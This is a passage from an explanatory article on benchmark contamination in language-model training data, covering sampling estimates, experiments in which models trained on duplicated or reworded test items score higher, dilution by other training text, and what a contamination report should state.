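| Copies in the corpus | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
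|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The number of matching passages is easy to scale up: if a 1% sample contains 40, the best estimate for the corpus is 4,000. The share of benchmark items with a match can't be scaled up this way, because it depends on how the copies are distributed among the items. If the same sample contains copies of 5% of the items, the corpus could have 500 copies of each of those items and none of the others, or five copies of every item.

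Searching half of the sample helps distinguish the two cases. The half-sample would still contain copies of 4.6% of the benchmark with 500 copies of a few items, but only 2.5% with five copies of everything. If the share of items with a match nearly doubles whenever the sample does, most of the contamination is probably still undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that copies enter the sample independently. If the researcher samples whole documents, copies in the same document enter together, so the researcher should count documents instead of passages.

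For Olmo 3, a search of the full pretraining data could raise the CodeForces figure, but the MBPP figure is already 100%.

### Training on the duplicates

Researchers can find out whether matches raise scores by training a model on them. Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded test items, then tested the models on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
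| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval, translated into C | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 48.2 |

These results show that training on paraphrases can be enough to inflate a score, but the exposure was extreme. For MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test set 16 times, with no other text mixed in. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) also found inflated scores when models that handle both images and text trained on paraphrased items.

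Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether the benefit spreads to other items. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on both halves. For MuSR, they made duplicates by writing new murder mysteries from the same clues. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate or sources of text.

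| Training text | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88 / 86–88 | 28–39 / 28–37 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Closest passages that aren't duplicates | 65–69 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the gain was about 20 points for both seen and unseen items. Singh and colleagues' method of comparing flagged with unflagged items would therefore have shown almost no gain. The method can underestimate the effect of contamination when training on some items improves performance on the rest.

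The passages that were close only in cosine similarity raised scores little or not at all, and they lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. This is a reason to confirm matches before reporting them as contamination. It is weaker evidence that similar text is harmless, because the closest matches for these two benchmarks were very unlike the test items. A better test would use new problems of the same type and difficulty.

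### The rate of 4 in 10,000

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. After ten passes through this data, the models scored higher on the unseen items than models trained on the original 10,000 examples, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. The Olmo result is the least convincing because there was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap came from a drop in the clean model's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%.

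The dose of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, where the judge accepted about 40% of the pairs drawn from the top 0.1% of cosine scores (40% of 0.1% is 4 in 10,000). At that rate, 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates of each task, but the paper's appendix gives the number as "tens to one hundred" for each task in all the data searched.

Much of the gap arises because the judge read only 500 sampled pairs per task, so it could confirm at most 500 duplicates, while the 140,000 includes texts that nobody checked. But the figures still don't agree, since 40% of 500 is 200. If the lower count reflects the second, stricter judge, that judge confirmed at most 100 of the 500 pairs, and the rate is at most 2 in 10,000.

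The rate is also hard to believe for the corpus as a whole. At 4 in 10,000 for each of 257 tasks, duplicates of MBPP would make up about 10% of the training texts, unless many texts duplicate several tasks. A general web corpus is unlikely to contain that many beginners' programming exercises. The sample weighted each dataset equally, although nearly all the text came from pretraining, so a high rate in the fine-tuning data could have raised the average. In the fine-tuning set of two million prompts, the rate would mean 800 duplicates per task, which is more plausible for tasks as common as picking out the even numbers in a list.

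Applying the rate to MuSR is harder to justify, because the search found none of its items naturally duplicated. The experiment estimates what would happen if long murder mysteries were duplicated as often as simple Python tasks. It also duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR story, and the models may have improved partly from practice with the format.

### How other training text dilutes the effect

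How much a few copies of a benchmark question raise a model's accuracy depends on how much other text the model trains on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) added exact copies of benchmark questions to the pretraining data of small models. When the models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Twelve copies raised the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on about 5 billion tokens, but produced no detectable gain when it trained on about 37 billion.

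They also added four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from Ai2. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Ordinary pretraining for 13% of the remaining time then removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points. Copies in the last stages of training are therefore more worrying than early ones, because the model sees less text afterwards.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies they jumped to the ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training tokens.

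When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test questions, the gains disappeared at every dose. Yang and colleagues' models did transfer what they learned between reworded and original questions, but those models were about 20 to 40 times larger and could already solve some of the problems. The clean models in the MATH experiment solved almost none, so the contaminated ones could do little beyond reproducing memorized answers.

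Fröbe and colleagues found a similar dilution in models that rank search results. They kept the number of leaked queries for Robust04 at 500 and added unrelated queries until the largest training set had 64,000. Leakage sometimes improved the rankings, but most of the improvements were small and not statistically significant, and they shrank as leaked queries became a smaller share of the training data. Even in the largest set, leaked queries made up 0.8% of the total. The real share is about 20 times lower, at roughly 4 in 10,000 for all the topics together. (The MBPP rate is 4 in 10,000 for each task.)

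Small effects can still change which system looks best. On Robust04, the model KNRM had an nDCG@10 of 0.194 without leakage, behind the model Duet at 0.201. With leakage, KNRM scored 0.214, which would have put it ahead of Duet. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

### Learning or leakage

Singh and colleagues object more fundamentally to counting similar text as contamination, because a model that does better than chance must have learned from training data, and that data will often resemble the test. A model can't answer a question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich unless it has read about the sandwich. They would count a verbatim copy of the question as contamination, but probably not other sentences that state the same fact. They expect embeddings to make this distinction harder, because both kinds of text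 can score high.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the related objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training, and that this benefits users. They accept this but argue that developers should then say openly that the training and test data are not separate.

Whether a duplicate matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A company that needs short Python functions has little reason to care that the model was trained on thousands of similar ones. But if the score is meant to show that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, semantic duplicates make it weaker evidence, even if each one is good training data.

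A control benchmark, which tests the same ability with different items, can help separate memorization from broader learning. After training on duplicates of MBPP, Olmo 3's score on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something about programming beyond MBPP. But the two benchmarks contain similar tasks, and some of the duplicates may have helped with both. For MuSR, the control score stayed flat at 28%, but guessing gives about 24%, so that control may have been too hard to reveal any improvement.

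### What a report should state

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the share of contaminated items, the estimated gain and the threshold. A report on a cosine check also needs to describe the vectors, the passages and the judge, because they affect the result. The example below uses the invented benchmark of 1,000 items from the section on error rates.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
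| Vectors | Name and version of the embedding model; question and answer joined |
| Passages | Windows of 200 tokens, starting every 100 tokens; no minimum length |
| Text searched | 1% of pretraining and all later data, with matches listed by stage |
| Threshold | 0.55 for every item, chosen on a separate set of labelled pairs |
| Labelled sample | 50 contaminated and 200 clean items, half of them short; two reviewers; definition of a duplicate attached |
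| Error rates for items | Sensitivity 0.60 (30 of 50), specificity 0.95 (190 of 200) |
| Results by length | Short: 24% flagged, 20% corrected. Long: 16% flagged, 40% corrected |
| Overall share of items | 20% flagged, 30% corrected, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 41% |
| Effect on the score | Accuracy on flagged and unflagged items, and on a control benchmark |

The corrected figures in this example apply only to the text searched, so the report should also give the number of matching passages per item. An item with dozens of matches in a 1% sample almost certainly has thousands in the corpus, while one with a single match may have only a few. Publishing the flagged pairs lets other researchers apply a stricter or looser definition of a duplicate without repeating the search.
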